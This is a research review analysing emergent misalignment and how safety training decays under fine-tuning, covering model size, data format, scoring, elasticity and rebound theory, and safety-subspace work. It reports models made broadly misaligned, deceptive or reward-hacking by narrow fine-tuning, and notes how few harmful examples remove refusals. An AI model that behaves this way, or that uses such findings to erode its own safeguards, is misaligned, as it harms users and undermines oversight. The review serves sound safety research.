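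The checkpoints support the second reading, at least for code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the task by update 8 with no detectable misalignment. If large models generalise broadly as they learn, misalignment should have appeared by then. The last safe update also comes later in smaller models, from 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 32 for Qwen3-30B-Base. If that pattern holds, an 8-billion-parameter model might become misaligned at update 60 or 100, which the experiment never reached. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is an exception, because it has the same 671 billion parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1 but stayed safe until update 36.

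Larger models seem to need fewer examples for this kind of learning. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples it took to correct faults in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The number fell with model size $N$ roughly as $N^{-1.05}$ for untruthfulness and $N^{-0.52}$ for risky dispositions. By those fits, a model ten times larger needs about an eleventh as many examples to correct untruthfulness and 30% as many to correct risky dispositions. The advantage for truthfulness shrank a lot when each model's target was set relative to its own starting error, and the experiment taught good behaviour instead of bad. Still, the results make it likely that DeepSeek-V3.1 went further past the point of convergence than an 8-billion-parameter Llama did.

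Other evidence makes the idea of a separate, late phase less convincing. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, followed Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4 models through fine-tuning on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but none clearly left the model better aligned at the same or lower loss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the first gradient step of fine-tuning already pushed Qwen2.5-14B towards broad misalignment.

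These findings are compatible with a late onset of misalignment. A model's insecure-coding score can level off while its training loss keeps falling, because the model keeps growing more confident in the exact flawed replies it was trained on. If misalignment follows the loss, it would keep growing after the score levels off, and on a coarse test it would seem to begin only at that point. In addition, much of the other work trained models on bad advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein also saw an early onset with that kind of data.

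The medical runs are harder to explain by overtraining. Misalignment began within about four updates at almost every size, so the large models didn't start earlier, yet they ended up the most misaligned. Broader generalisation fits this result better, but the evidence isn't decisive. The final scores come from update 40, long after most of the learning, and the large models may have fitted the harmful advice more closely by then.

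Overtraining therefore seems to explain much of the result for insecure code, while for bad advice the larger models probably learn more from the same run, as they did in the data-poisoning experiments. The most helpful experiment would be to train the smaller models for longer, which Schreiber and Goldstein didn't do. If an 8-billion-parameter model became misaligned after 200 updates, size would mainly affect how quickly models become misaligned. The experiment would also need to compare models whose code was equally insecure, because the share of the task learned is relative to each model's own final level, so a small model at 100% may still write safer code than a large one at 90%.

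### Strong effects in small models

Other experiments have produced emergent misalignment in models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters, so the effect has no general minimum size near that number. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports instead of insecure code, and reported the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

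Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three datasets. They asked each resulting model 168 questions from outside its training domain, eight times each. After training on the medical data, 26.8% of answers were misaligned but coherent, compared with 34.5% for the financial data and 27.3% for the sports data. Those rates are high for a 3-billion-parameter model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight original questions 7.5% of the time.

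In *Thought Crime*, Chua and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of Qwen3 fine-tuned on medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 0% to 9% of the time. This supports a size effect within one model family. But when Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, its misalignment rate was 0%, so changing the dataset made as much difference as any that has been attributed to size.

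In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, where an assistant satisfies the letter of a scoring rule but not its purpose, for instance by stuffing an answer with the words a grader looks for. They found stronger misalignment in larger models and little or none in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. Because the examples involved harmless tasks, they may need more training or a more capable model to cause broader misalignment.

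Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which covered models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, is the only study to find the opposite trend. Larger models were less misaligned (correlation −0.63), but the result was not significant (p = 0.07), and Schreiber and Goldstein calculate that the test had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real effect. Misalignment was also uniformly low, so there was little variation for size to explain. Schreiber and Goldstein's own results in that range are also close to zero. The two studies therefore barely conflict, since neither finds a dependable size effect below about 30 billion parameters.

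A different kind of training did cause more severe misalignment in larger Qwen3 models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own output. In each round, the model answered a prompt with a harmless extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", and then learned to give the same answer without the cue. They used 20 harmful prompts that every model initially handled safely. In Qwen3-14B, the share of harmful requests answered on SORRY-Bench, a safety test, rose from 31% to 97%.

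In that result, models lost refusals on harmful prompts after training on harmful prompts, which is a much narrower generalisation than from training on code to talk of world domination. It still suggests that, under some kinds of training, larger size can make trained traits less durable even in models well below 200 billion parameters.

### Data, questions and scoring

How close the fine-tuning data is to the test questions explains much of the disagreement between experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this closeness by comparing a model's internal activations on each test prompt before fine-tuning with its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, with models of 14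 to 32 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73.

They also moved the same content between formats. Bad advice about blood donation, for example, became a small program with fields for exercise and supplements, and insecure code became a conversation in which the assistant recommends the insecure approach. Training on the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the advice versions. Changing the format may alter more than the data's distance from the test questions, since a model trained on code sometimes answers ordinary questions in code. Still, the result explains why the insecure-code dataset is a weak test for small models. They have to generalize from Python functions to questions about power and violence, while bad medical advice is already similar to the test questions.

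Domingues and colleagues provide the best check on this because they used one procedure for eight open models and 13 datasets. They scored each model on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They scaled each change by how much worse the behaviour could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift over 13 datasets |
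|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Broad misalignment showed no clear relation to model size. Within families, the two sizes of Gemma-3 scored almost the same, and Qwen3-8B changed slightly more than Qwen3-32B, the reverse of what Chua and colleagues found on medical data. Some of this could be noise, because each combination had only one training run. Qwen3-8B also became much less coherent, and the scores leave out incoherent answers. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points of general capability, which may account for part of its very high score.

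How misaligned Llama-3.3-70B became depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect from fine-tuning it on insecure code, but it was the second most affected model in this comparison, where most of the datasets contain no code.

The choice of questions can completely hide an effect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, although the same models had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues selected those questions after seeing that they drew interesting answers, and that the misalignment rate was 20% on them but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even among the eight, the gap between Schreiber and Goldstein's two copies of GPT-4o ranged from 2 points on the question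 where the user complained about a husband to 32 points on the one about the model's wish.

Misalignment rates also depend on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026, *Position*) rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate moved from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. Without a harmless control, a rate of a few percent in a small model is therefore very weak evidence of broad misalignment, and differences of a few points between papers are no evidence about the effect of model size.

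The size effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's data still holds, because they scored every model the same way and gave each its own control. It applies to a fixed, short fine-tuning run on data very different from the test questions. When the data is closer to ordinary conversation, small models also become broadly misaligned, and below about 70 billion parameters the differences between models depend more on the data and the particular model than on parameter count.

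### Models released in 2026

The two newest models in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least on average. The evidence for each is weaker than the averages suggest, so this result doesn't establish that recent models are sturdier.

Gemma-4-31B's average shift is low because it hardly changed on most behaviours, but its deception increased substantially, with a scaled shift of 0.425. From a starting rate of 50%, for example, that would be an increase to about 71%. The models in this comparison were already deceptive on 46% to 70% of the test items before fine-tuning, so the scaled figure makes the increase look larger than it is in percentage points.

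Qwen3.8-27B's overall misalignment rate barely changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning had converged and was active during the tests. They suggest the result may be due to their LoRA setup, which did not modify the mechanism that replaces ordinary attention in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Another fine-tuning method might have had more effect, so this result is weak evidence that the model's character is durable.

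Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier 2026 model from the same line, was susceptible. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code, adding a few random tokens to the end of the eight original questions produced an average spread of 70 points in its harmfulness score on a 100-point scale. A handful of fixed questions could therefore make the same model look either safe or badly misaligned, depending on their wording.

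None of these 2026 models has more than 31 billion parameters. The finding that fine-tuning on insecure code reliably misaligns models above 200 billion parameters still depends on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

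## Why fine-tuned models drift back towards pretraining behaviour

Fine-tuned models may also lose trained traits because pretraining uses vastly more data than alignment. Further training of almost any kind might therefore weaken the alignment and let the pretraining behaviour return. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency elasticity.

Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, which makes aligning it harder than undoing the alignment. Rebound is the tendency of models aligned with more data to lose their alignment faster when fine-tuned on data that trains the opposite behaviour. Ji and colleagues also report that rebound gets stronger with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. If they are right, larger models and more thoroughly aligned models lose their alignment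 faster early in fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what the size and prior-alignment hypotheses predict.

### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gives probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Lowering the training loss is therefore equivalent to shortening the code.

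Ji and colleagues treat a model's whole training history as a single compression problem. The model has to encode a pretraining set $D_p$, an alignment set $D_a$ and a small downstream set $D_t$, which they call the perturbation. If $p_i(x)$ is the frequency of response $x$ in dataset $i$, the best single code for all three follows the mixture

$$q(x) = \frac{|D_p|\,p_p(x) + |D_a|\,p_a(x) + |D_t|\,p_t(x)}{|D_p| + |D_a| + |D_t|},$$

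so each dataset counts in proportion to its size.

Their theorem concerns what happens as the downstream set starts to grow. Let $H_p$ and $H_a$ be the average code lengths for the pretraining and alignment data, and let $k = |D_p|/|D_a|$. In the version on the project page at Peking University, the code for the alignment data gets longer, the code for the pretraining data gets shorter, and the two changes differ by a factor of about $k$:

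$$\Delta H_a \approx -k\,\Delta H_p.$$

We can see where the factor comes from without going through the long published proof. Before any downstream data is added, the mixture is the shortest possible code for the pretraining and alignment data together. A small change near this minimum has almost no effect on the total code length, so $|D_p|\,\Delta H_p + |D_a|\,\Delta H_a \approx 0$. If the total code length of the alignment data increases, that of the pretraining data decreases by about the same amount. Because the alignment set has far fewer examples, its code length changes much more per example.

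### An example with a ratio of 10,000

Suppose the pretraining set has 100 million examples, the alignment set 10,000 and the downstream set 100, so $k$ is 10,000. If the downstream data lengthens the code for each alignment example by a millionth of a bit, it shortens the code for each pretraining example by a ten-billionth of a bit. The total code length therefore rises by 0.01 bits for the alignment set and falls by the same amount for the pretraining set.

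Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and alignment to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, which represents the size of its dataset. With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the pretraining spring stretches by a thousandth of a millimetre when the alignment spring stretches by a centimetre.

The spring comparison is less helpful for predicting what more alignment data would do, because two natural readings of it give opposite answers. In one, a larger alignment set is a stiffer spring, which should stretch less under the same force, so alignment should last longer. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains rebound with the other reading, in which deeper alignment takes the model further from its stable pretrained state, so the force pulling it back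 is stronger. The paper extends this to single training examples, and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do the most to trigger the return.

### Where the theorem departs from real fine-tuning

The changes in the example are extremely small and couldn't be much larger. Adding 100 examples to about 100 million reduces any response's share of the mixture by at most one part in a million, which adds at most 1.4 millionths of a bit to its code length. Even if we count only harmful requests and assume pretraining contained none, 100 compliant answers alongside 10,000 refusals would make up about 1% of the mixture. Yet Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests.

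The theorem gives such small changes because it assumes the model is trained on all the data jointly. Real fine-tuning violates this assumption more clearly than any of the others. It comes after pretraining and makes several passes over the downstream data alone, so the latest examples count for far more than their share of the total. The theorem may still usefully describe which behaviour is harder to change, but it can't explain why a few hundred examples do so much damage.

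The theorem also assumes that every dataset has a Pareto shape with the same parameters, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory, but it's probably not the most serious one, because the argument about the minimum doesn't use it.

That argument needs the old data to overlap with the new. If the downstream responses were unlike anything in the mixture, the pretraining and alignment data would both lose the same share to them, and the factor of $k$ would disappear. The project page deals with this by assuming that the pretraining set has three equal parts, one distributed like the alignment data and another like the downstream data. Web text contains some refusals and some harmful instructions, but neither makes up anywhere near a third of it.

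The theorem doesn't predict rebound either. The most an alignment example can lose depends on the size of the downstream set relative to all other data, nearly all of which is pretraining data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 alignment examples therefore makes almost no difference to this maximum. More pretraining data lowers it, even though it raises the ratio $k$. The number of parameters isn't in the theorem. The claims that matter most for durability, about model size and the amount of alignment, therefore depend on the experiments.

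### Forward and inverse training on Llama models

To test whether pretrained models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B for one pass over a dataset and saved each model at three points. They then collected each saved version's answers to new prompts. In forward training, an earlier version learned from a later version's answers. In inverse training, a later version learned from an earlier version's answers. If pretrained models resist alignment, inverse training should be easier than forward training.

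The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. The table averages the published results over the three models and three pairs of versions.

| Fine-tuning data | Inverse loss | Forward loss | Inverse lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 0.201 | 0.240 | 16% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.192 | 0.217 | 11% |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.242 | 0.256 | 5% |

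The difference is smallest for safety, the trait of most interest here. In one comparison on Llama-2-13B, the losses were 0.2320 and 0.2327. Resistance also did not clearly grow with model size. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, the average gap narrowed on Alpaca, widened slightly on TruthfulQA and stayed about the same on BeaverTails.

A model can have a lower loss without having had less to learn, because loss also depends on how varied the target answers are, and an earlier version might give more predictable ones. Ji and colleagues partly dealt with this by measuring KL divergence on Llama-2-7B, which removes that effect. For the first two versions, inverse training again came out lower, at 0.280 against 0.457.

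The design has a second problem that the KL measurement doesn't solve. The later version had only recently moved on from the earlier version's state, so returning to it could be easier whether or not pretraining exerts any pull. A fairer test would fine-tune the model in two new directions, one closer to its pretraining behaviour and one equally far away.

### Rebound after 1,000 to 10,000 examples

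The rebound experiments used the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B. For one task, Ji and colleagues trained the models to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, then trained them on negative reviews. For the other, they trained the models on safe answers from BeaverTails, then on unsafe ones. The positive or safe sets had 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, and the negative or unsafe sets had 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000. A classifier measured the share of positive reviews, and another model scored the safety of each answer.

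The models with more positive or safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster with a small amount of opposing data and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the early drop to rebound from a state far from pretraining behaviour, and the slower decline to resistance to further change once the model is close to that behaviour.

A faster drop in safety is, by itself, weak evidence that extra alignment training makes a model's safety less durable, because a safer model has further to fall. A lower final level of safety is much harder to explain this way. If a model trained on 10,000 safe examples ends up less safe than one trained on 1,000, after both are fine-tuned on the same unsafe data, then the extra alignment training has reduced durability by every measure described earlier.

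Another possible reason is practice at the task. A model trained on 10,000 positive film reviews has had more practice at writing film reviews than one trained on 1,000. When both are then trained on negative reviews, the first may only need to change the tone, while the second is still learning the format. The same could be true of question-and-answer pairs about safety. One way to check would be to train every model on 10,000 reviews and vary only how many are positive.

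On the review task, Ji and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B rebounded in the same way when they replaced supervised fine-tuning in the opposing stage with any of four preference-based methods. It also rebounded when they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones. This supports the idea that models generally tend to undo recent training, but a model that simply learns quickly would produce the same results.

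### Larger Qwen models and longer TinyLlama pretraining

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of size on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, using the same two tasks. Larger models declined faster at first under opposing data, then more slowly. The pattern held when they used preference optimisation for the opposing stage and when they trained on negative reviews first, but they ran both checks only on film reviews.

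The experiments on pretraining data size used TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released versions from different points in pretraining. The versions trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as the Qwen models, with the longest-trained version falling fastest at first. On film reviews, the versions trained on 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens also showed this pattern.

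This means that a larger model should appear less durable after a few hundred opposing examples. The effect of a few thousand is less clear, because the larger model's later decline is slower. A model trained on more alignment data should also lose more at first, though experiments with other kinds of safety training have found that more safety data protects against such loss. Both predictions concern fine-tuning on directly opposed data, since neither the experiments with reviews nor those with BeaverTails answers tested how unrelated fine-tuning affects a trait.

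These results agree with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from the same harmful examples, but higher plasticity can explain them without elasticity. A model with higher plasticity learns the opposing data sooner, and once it has learned most of it, further examples change it less. This produces a fast early decline and a slow later one without any pull from pretraining. If Ji and colleagues used one learning rate for every size, larger effective steps could also have contributed. The TinyLlama result might occur because long pretraining makes models more sensitive to any change.

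The comparison also covers a narrow range of sizes, with three models from one family and none above 7 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues found elasticity in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 on the review task, but this doesn't show whether large models rebound more than small ones. They leave to future work the question of how quickly elasticity grows with size.

The alignment sets are also small. The largest has 10,000 examples, all of one kind, while developers of commercial assistants use far more data and several stages of training. Comparing models trained on 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers may therefore be weak evidence of how lightly and heavily aligned assistants differ. A positive tone in film reviews is also a poor proxy for honesty or character. The safety score is closer to a real trait, but it averages ratings of answers and doesn't show how often a model refused.

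### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains rebound without appealing to pretraining. It calculates how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability $S$ that a model gives an aligned answer. This approach fits practice better than joint compression does, because it follows training one step at a time.

The simplest case has answers of a single token and no spillover between tokens. Let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ among the model's aligned answers, $b_i$ its probability among the non-aligned ones, and $p_i$ its frequency in the new data. Then

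$$\Delta S \propto S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right].$$

The first sum is the driving force, which is positive when the new data resembles the model's aligned answers. The other two terms are the rebound force. They arise because fine-tuning shifts probability from what the model currently predicts to the new data.

The formula shows why narrow alignment might be fragile. Suppose $S = 0.9$ and $\sum b_i^2 = 0.1$. If every aligned answer is the same token, $\sum a_i^2 = 1$ and the rebound force is −0.89. If the aligned answers are spread evenly over four tokens, $\sum a_i^2 = 0.25$ and the force is about −0.22, a quarter as strong.

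Stronger alignment doesn't always bring a faster early fall, at least in this simplified case. The term that pulls an aligned model back grows with $S$, but the factor $S(1-S)$ outside the bracket shrinks as $S$ approaches 1. Their product is proportional to $S^2(1-S)$, which peaks at $S = 2/3$. A model that is already 99% aligned should therefore lose alignment slowly at first.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which they first fine-tuned on Alpaca to follow instructions. They then trained the models on safe answers and afterwards on unsafe BeaverTails answers, with three random seeds. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. This partly replicates rebound, since a model that starts safer and reaches the baseline just as soon loses safety faster. But their models returned to the same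 baseline, whereas Ji and colleagues found that models with more positive training finished lower. Models also recovered quickly from training on misaligned answers, as a few steps on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour.

They then held the trait constant and varied the diversity of the safety data, from a single fixed refusal template to answers rewritten in many styles. Models trained on narrower data lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. The order was the same when the later data was Alpaca, which is not designed to attack safety. However, the models had trained on Alpaca before their safety training, so this stage was partly a return to familiar data rather than a neutral disturbance.

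If the diversity result holds, the number of alignment examples is an incomplete measure of prior alignment. It also leaves out how similar the alignment data is to the later fine-tuning data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026), low similarity made safety more durable, reducing the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. Ji and colleagues drew their opposing sets from the same sources as their alignment sets, so the two were probably very similar, and the rebound may have been stronger than it would be under ordinary downstream fine-tuning.

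Huang and colleagues also found that a model still differs from the original after its behaviour has returned to baseline. In versions of Gemma-2-2B whose safety score had returned to baseline, they measured the probability of the safe answers from earlier training. Averaged over three seeds, the typical probability per token was 25% in the base model, 32% after 128 steps of safety training and its reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and its reversal. The rise above the base model could partly reflect training on similar questions during the reversal, but the difference between 128 and 1,024 steps suggests that longer safety training leaves a larger effect after reversal.

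A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain that difference, because it should erase the effects of earlier training equally in every model. The remaining trace also sped up recovery when Huang and colleagues trained the models on the safe answers again. Starting from the same safety score, models with longer original safety training recovered faster. More alignment may therefore make a lost trait easier to restore even where it doesn't slow the loss. Misalignment also returned quickly, after only a few steps of renewed harmful training in models that had seemed repaired.

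## Whether more safety training makes safety last longer

In the rebound experiments, models aligned with more data lost their alignment faster and ended up worse, but other researchers find that more safety data leaves a model safer after later fine-tuning. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the loss of alignment, and part may come from what the safety data contains.

### Maths training after 22,500 to 65,600 safety examples

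In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of the base model Llama-2-7B on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 and 65,600 preference examples. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and tested it on 100 harmful requests. Before the maths training, no version complied with more than one request. Afterwards, by their summary, the attack success rate was 33% for the version with the least safety data and 15% for the version with the most.

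The 33% figure is doubtful because the detailed results for the same experiment give 53%. A later comparison gives 47%, and it gives 11% instead of 15% for the most heavily trained version. Depending on which figures are right, the extra safety data made a difference of 18 to 38 percentage points. The two middle versions scored 32% and 36%, the reverse of the expected order, which is unsurprising with 100 requests per test.

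All four versions started with almost the same refusal rate, so a different starting level can't explain the result. According to the detailed figures, the share of refusals retained rose from 47% to 85%. It is unclear whether the safety content was responsible, because nearly three times as many examples also meant nearly three times as many updates. The version with the most data was also more helpful in general, scoring 2.08 out of 5 against 1.36 for the version with the least.

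### How much of the safety change survives

To see what fine-tuning does to the weights, Perin and colleagues calculated how alignment had changed each weight matrix, $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$, by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this change into simple patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. The directions of the $k$ strongest patterns form what they call the safety subspace. Keeping only the three to six strongest patterns was enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%.

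They then measured what share of the total weight change lies in that subspace, before and after fine-tuning:

$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\|\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\|\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|}.$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ is the change from fine-tuning, $\text{Proj}_k$ keeps only the part inside the safety subspace, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. With $k = 10$, the share fell from 0.43 to 0.17 in the version with the least safety data and from 0.39 to 0.22 in the version with the most. The ratio $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ was therefore 0.39 for the first and 0.56 for the second. Versions with a higher ratio generally lost less of their safety.

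Perin and colleagues interpret a low ratio as fine-tuning counteracting the safety training. But the ratio can fall even if fine-tuning leaves the safety change completely intact. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights in directions unrelated to safety. The numerator of $R_{\text{ft}}$ then barely changes, while the denominator grows, and

$$\frac{R_{\text{ft}}}{R_{\text{align}}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\left(\|\Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|/\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|\right)^2}}.$$

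The ratio would be about 0.4 if the fine-tuning change were 2.3 times the size of the safety change, and about 0.55 if it were 1.5 times the size. These figures are close to the two measured values, so the ratio may mostly reflect the size of the safety change relative to the maths change. More safety training would then help simply by moving the weights further, so that the same fine-tuning disturbs them proportionally less.

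A second experiment fits that explanation. Perin and colleagues enlarged the safety change without any new data by taking the version with 65,600 examples and adding another 1.25 times the part of its safety change that lies in the top six directions. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions, this model complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with 52% for the unmodified version. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the figures were 9% and 63%. The modification also lowered helpfulness before fine-tuning from 2.08 to 1.79 and shortened some refusals to just "No". In one case it made the model less safe. When they modified the version with 22,500 examples and then fine-tuned it on the identity-shifting conversations described earlier, which train a model to be absolutely obedient, the attack success rate was 81%, compared with 69% without the modification.

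### Why better-aligned models seem to fall harder

Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, found that models with higher initial alignment scores degraded more when fine-tuned on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002). Controlling for model size left the correlation unchanged.

They don't give a formula for degradation. The negative sign suggests they subtracted the starting score from the final score, so a loss is negative. In that case, the starting score is part of both correlated quantities, and a negative correlation is likely however the models behave.

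We can illustrate the problem by rolling one die for each imaginary model's starting score and another for its final score. A model that starts with a six can only stay level or fall, and one that starts with a one can only stay level or rise. Across many models, the starting score and the change therefore have a correlation of about −0.71, even though the starting score has no influence on the final score.

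More generally, let $X$ be the starting score and $Y$ the final score, with equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Then

$$\text{corr}(X,\,Y-X) = \frac{\rho-1}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

If the starting and final scores were equally spread out, unrelated scores ($\rho = 0$) would give −0.71. A result of −0.60 would correspond to $\rho = 0.28$, meaning that models that started better aligned also tended to finish slightly better aligned. If the final scores were about a third more spread out than the starting ones, −0.60 would mean that the two were unrelated. The better-aligned models would tend to finish worse only if the final scores were more spread out than that, and Schreiber and Goldstein don't report either spread. Controlling for size can't remove the problem, because it comes from subtracting the starting score from the final one.

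The p-value is also too low. A correlation of −0.60 gives p = 0.002 only with about 23 data points, which matches the number of training runs rather than the 12 open models. Two runs of the same model share a starting point, so they are not independent. With 12 data points, the same correlation would give p = 0.04.

A better test in their appendix uses the alignment delta, in which the starting score cancels out. Starting alignment did not predict the delta (r = −0.15, p = 0.50), but 23 runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that highly aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. The correlation does not support even this, because the subtraction would produce the same pattern after harmless training.

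The evidence would be stronger if better-aligned models ended with lower scores than the others, as Ji and colleagues report in their rebound experiments. Researchers could also correlate the change in score with the average of the starting and final scores. This correlation is zero if the starting and final scores are equally spread out, so subtracting one from the other doesn't create a trend by itself. The best design varies the amount of alignment given to one base model and compares versions that start from the same score, as Perin and colleagues did.

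### Base models and their instruct versions

Schreiber and Goldstein's results include four pairs of base and post-trained models, and the pairs don't agree on the effect of post-training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a larger alignment delta than its base model, which could mean that post-training made it more fragile. The table's figures are in points out of ten, averaged over two training runs where both exist.

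| Pair | Delta, base model | Delta, instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.82 | 3.74 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 instruct) | 1.53 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 (one run) | 0.20 |

The instruct model has the larger delta in two of the four pairs and the smaller delta in the other two. The difference for Llama-3.1-8B is negligible, so only the DeepSeek pair gives meaningful support to the claim that post-training makes models fragile. The Llama 70B pair is almost as strong evidence against that claim, although its two models come from different releases.

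Different starting scores also complicate these comparisons, because a base model that already completes many sentences badly can lose fewer points. Besides safety training, the two models in each pair differ in everything else post-training adds, including the ability to follow instructions.

### Harmless and opposed fine-tuning data

Perin and colleagues' main experiment used harmless maths problems, while the rebound experiments used data that directly opposed the trait. There are now enough results to check whether more safety training might make safety last longer when the fine-tuning data is harmless, but wear off more easily when the data opposes it.

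The experiments in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* are especially useful because they hold other assistant training constant. Every model was trained on the same 52,000 ordinary conversations, plus 0, 1,000, 5,000 or all 7,774 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer. In the table, the rows with 22,500 or 65,600 examples come from Perin and colleagues, and the others come from these experiments.

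| Model | Safety examples, less or more | Later fine-tuning | Harmful answers with less | Harmful answers with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 or 65,600 | GSM8K (harmless) | 47% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 or 65,600 | Alpaca (harmless) | 69% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 or 65,600 | Identity shifting (opposed) | 69% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 or 65,600 | GSM8K (harmless) | 12% | 22% |
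| Mistral-7B | 22,500 or 65,600 | Alpaca (harmless) | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 or 65,600 | Identity shifting (opposed) | 48% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 or 7,774 | Alpaca (harmless) | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 or 7,774 | SAMSum (harmless) | 49% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 or 7,774 | 100 harmful answers (opposed) | 76% | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 or 7,774 | Alpaca (harmless) | 59% | 38% |
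| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 or 7,774 | SAMSum (harmless) | 80% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 or 7,774 | 100 harmful answers (opposed) | 84% | 73% |

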